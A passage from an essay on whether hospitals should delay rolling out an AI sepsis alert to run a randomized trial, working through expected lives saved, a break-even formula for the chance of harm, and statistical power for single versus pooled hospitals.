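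The speed of change in AI is a better argument against long trials than against baselines. A new version makes an old trial less relevant, but records from before any version arrived remain useful for judging all of them. Frontier Economics argues that many AI projects are untested and carry unusual risks, so people learn more from each evaluation, which is a reason to scrutinize AI software more closely than a new rota.

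Sometimes a comparison does require a real delay. A simple calculation shows when that is worthwhile. Imagine 100 hospitals that each have about 20 sepsis deaths a month, as Duke did, or 2,000 in total. They expect to use a new alert for five years. There is an 80% chance that it cuts deaths by 5%, saving 100 people a month, and a 20% chance that it raises them by 5%, for example by distracting nurses from sicker patients. On average, then, it saves 60 people a month:

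0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60

All 100 hospitals can switch on the alert now and never measure its effect. Or a randomly chosen half can wait six months while the rest use it. After that, all 100 can use the alert if it helped or abandon it if it did harm.

| Expected lives saved | All start now | Half wait six months |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 months | 360 | 180 |
| Next 54 months | 3,240 | 4,320 |
| Total | 3,600 | 4,500 |

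Waiting leads to 180 more deaths in the first six months but prevents 1,080 later, because the hospitals stop using an alert that causes deaths. Each half would have about 6,000 deaths during the trial. A true difference of 300 is almost three times the typical chance variation, so the trial would nearly always show correctly whether the alert increases or reduces deaths, as long as the researchers used earlier records to adjust for differences between the hospitals.

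The answer depends mainly on how likely harm is and how long the hospitals will use the system. Let p be the chance of harm, d the delay and T the total period of use, both in months. If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the two sides balance when:

(d ÷ 2) × (1 − 2p) = (T − d) × p

The left side is what half the hospitals lose by waiting, and the right side is the harm that all of them later avoid. This simplifies to:

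p = d ÷ (2T)

With a six-month delay and five years of use, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 5%. If a new version will replace the alert after one year, the chance has to be above 25%, so the objection about obsolete models is a serious one for products that change completely every few months. If half the hospitals would have had to queue anyway, nothing is lost by waiting, and any chance of harm justifies it.

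The calculation leaves out systems that are merely useless. Testing such a system saves no lives directly, but it frees money and nurses' time for something better. The calculation also assumes that hospitals would act on a bad result.

Above all, a hospital should delay only if it can learn something from the delay. If a single hospital of Duke's size randomised its own patients for six months, it would have about 60 deaths in each group, and the trial would show the correct direction of the effect only about 61% of the time. Half of its patients would have gone without the system for a result not much better than chance. Such a hospital should join a trial with others if it can. Otherwise, it should switch on a promising system once staff are ready, keep its earlier records, and share them with hospitals doing the same.
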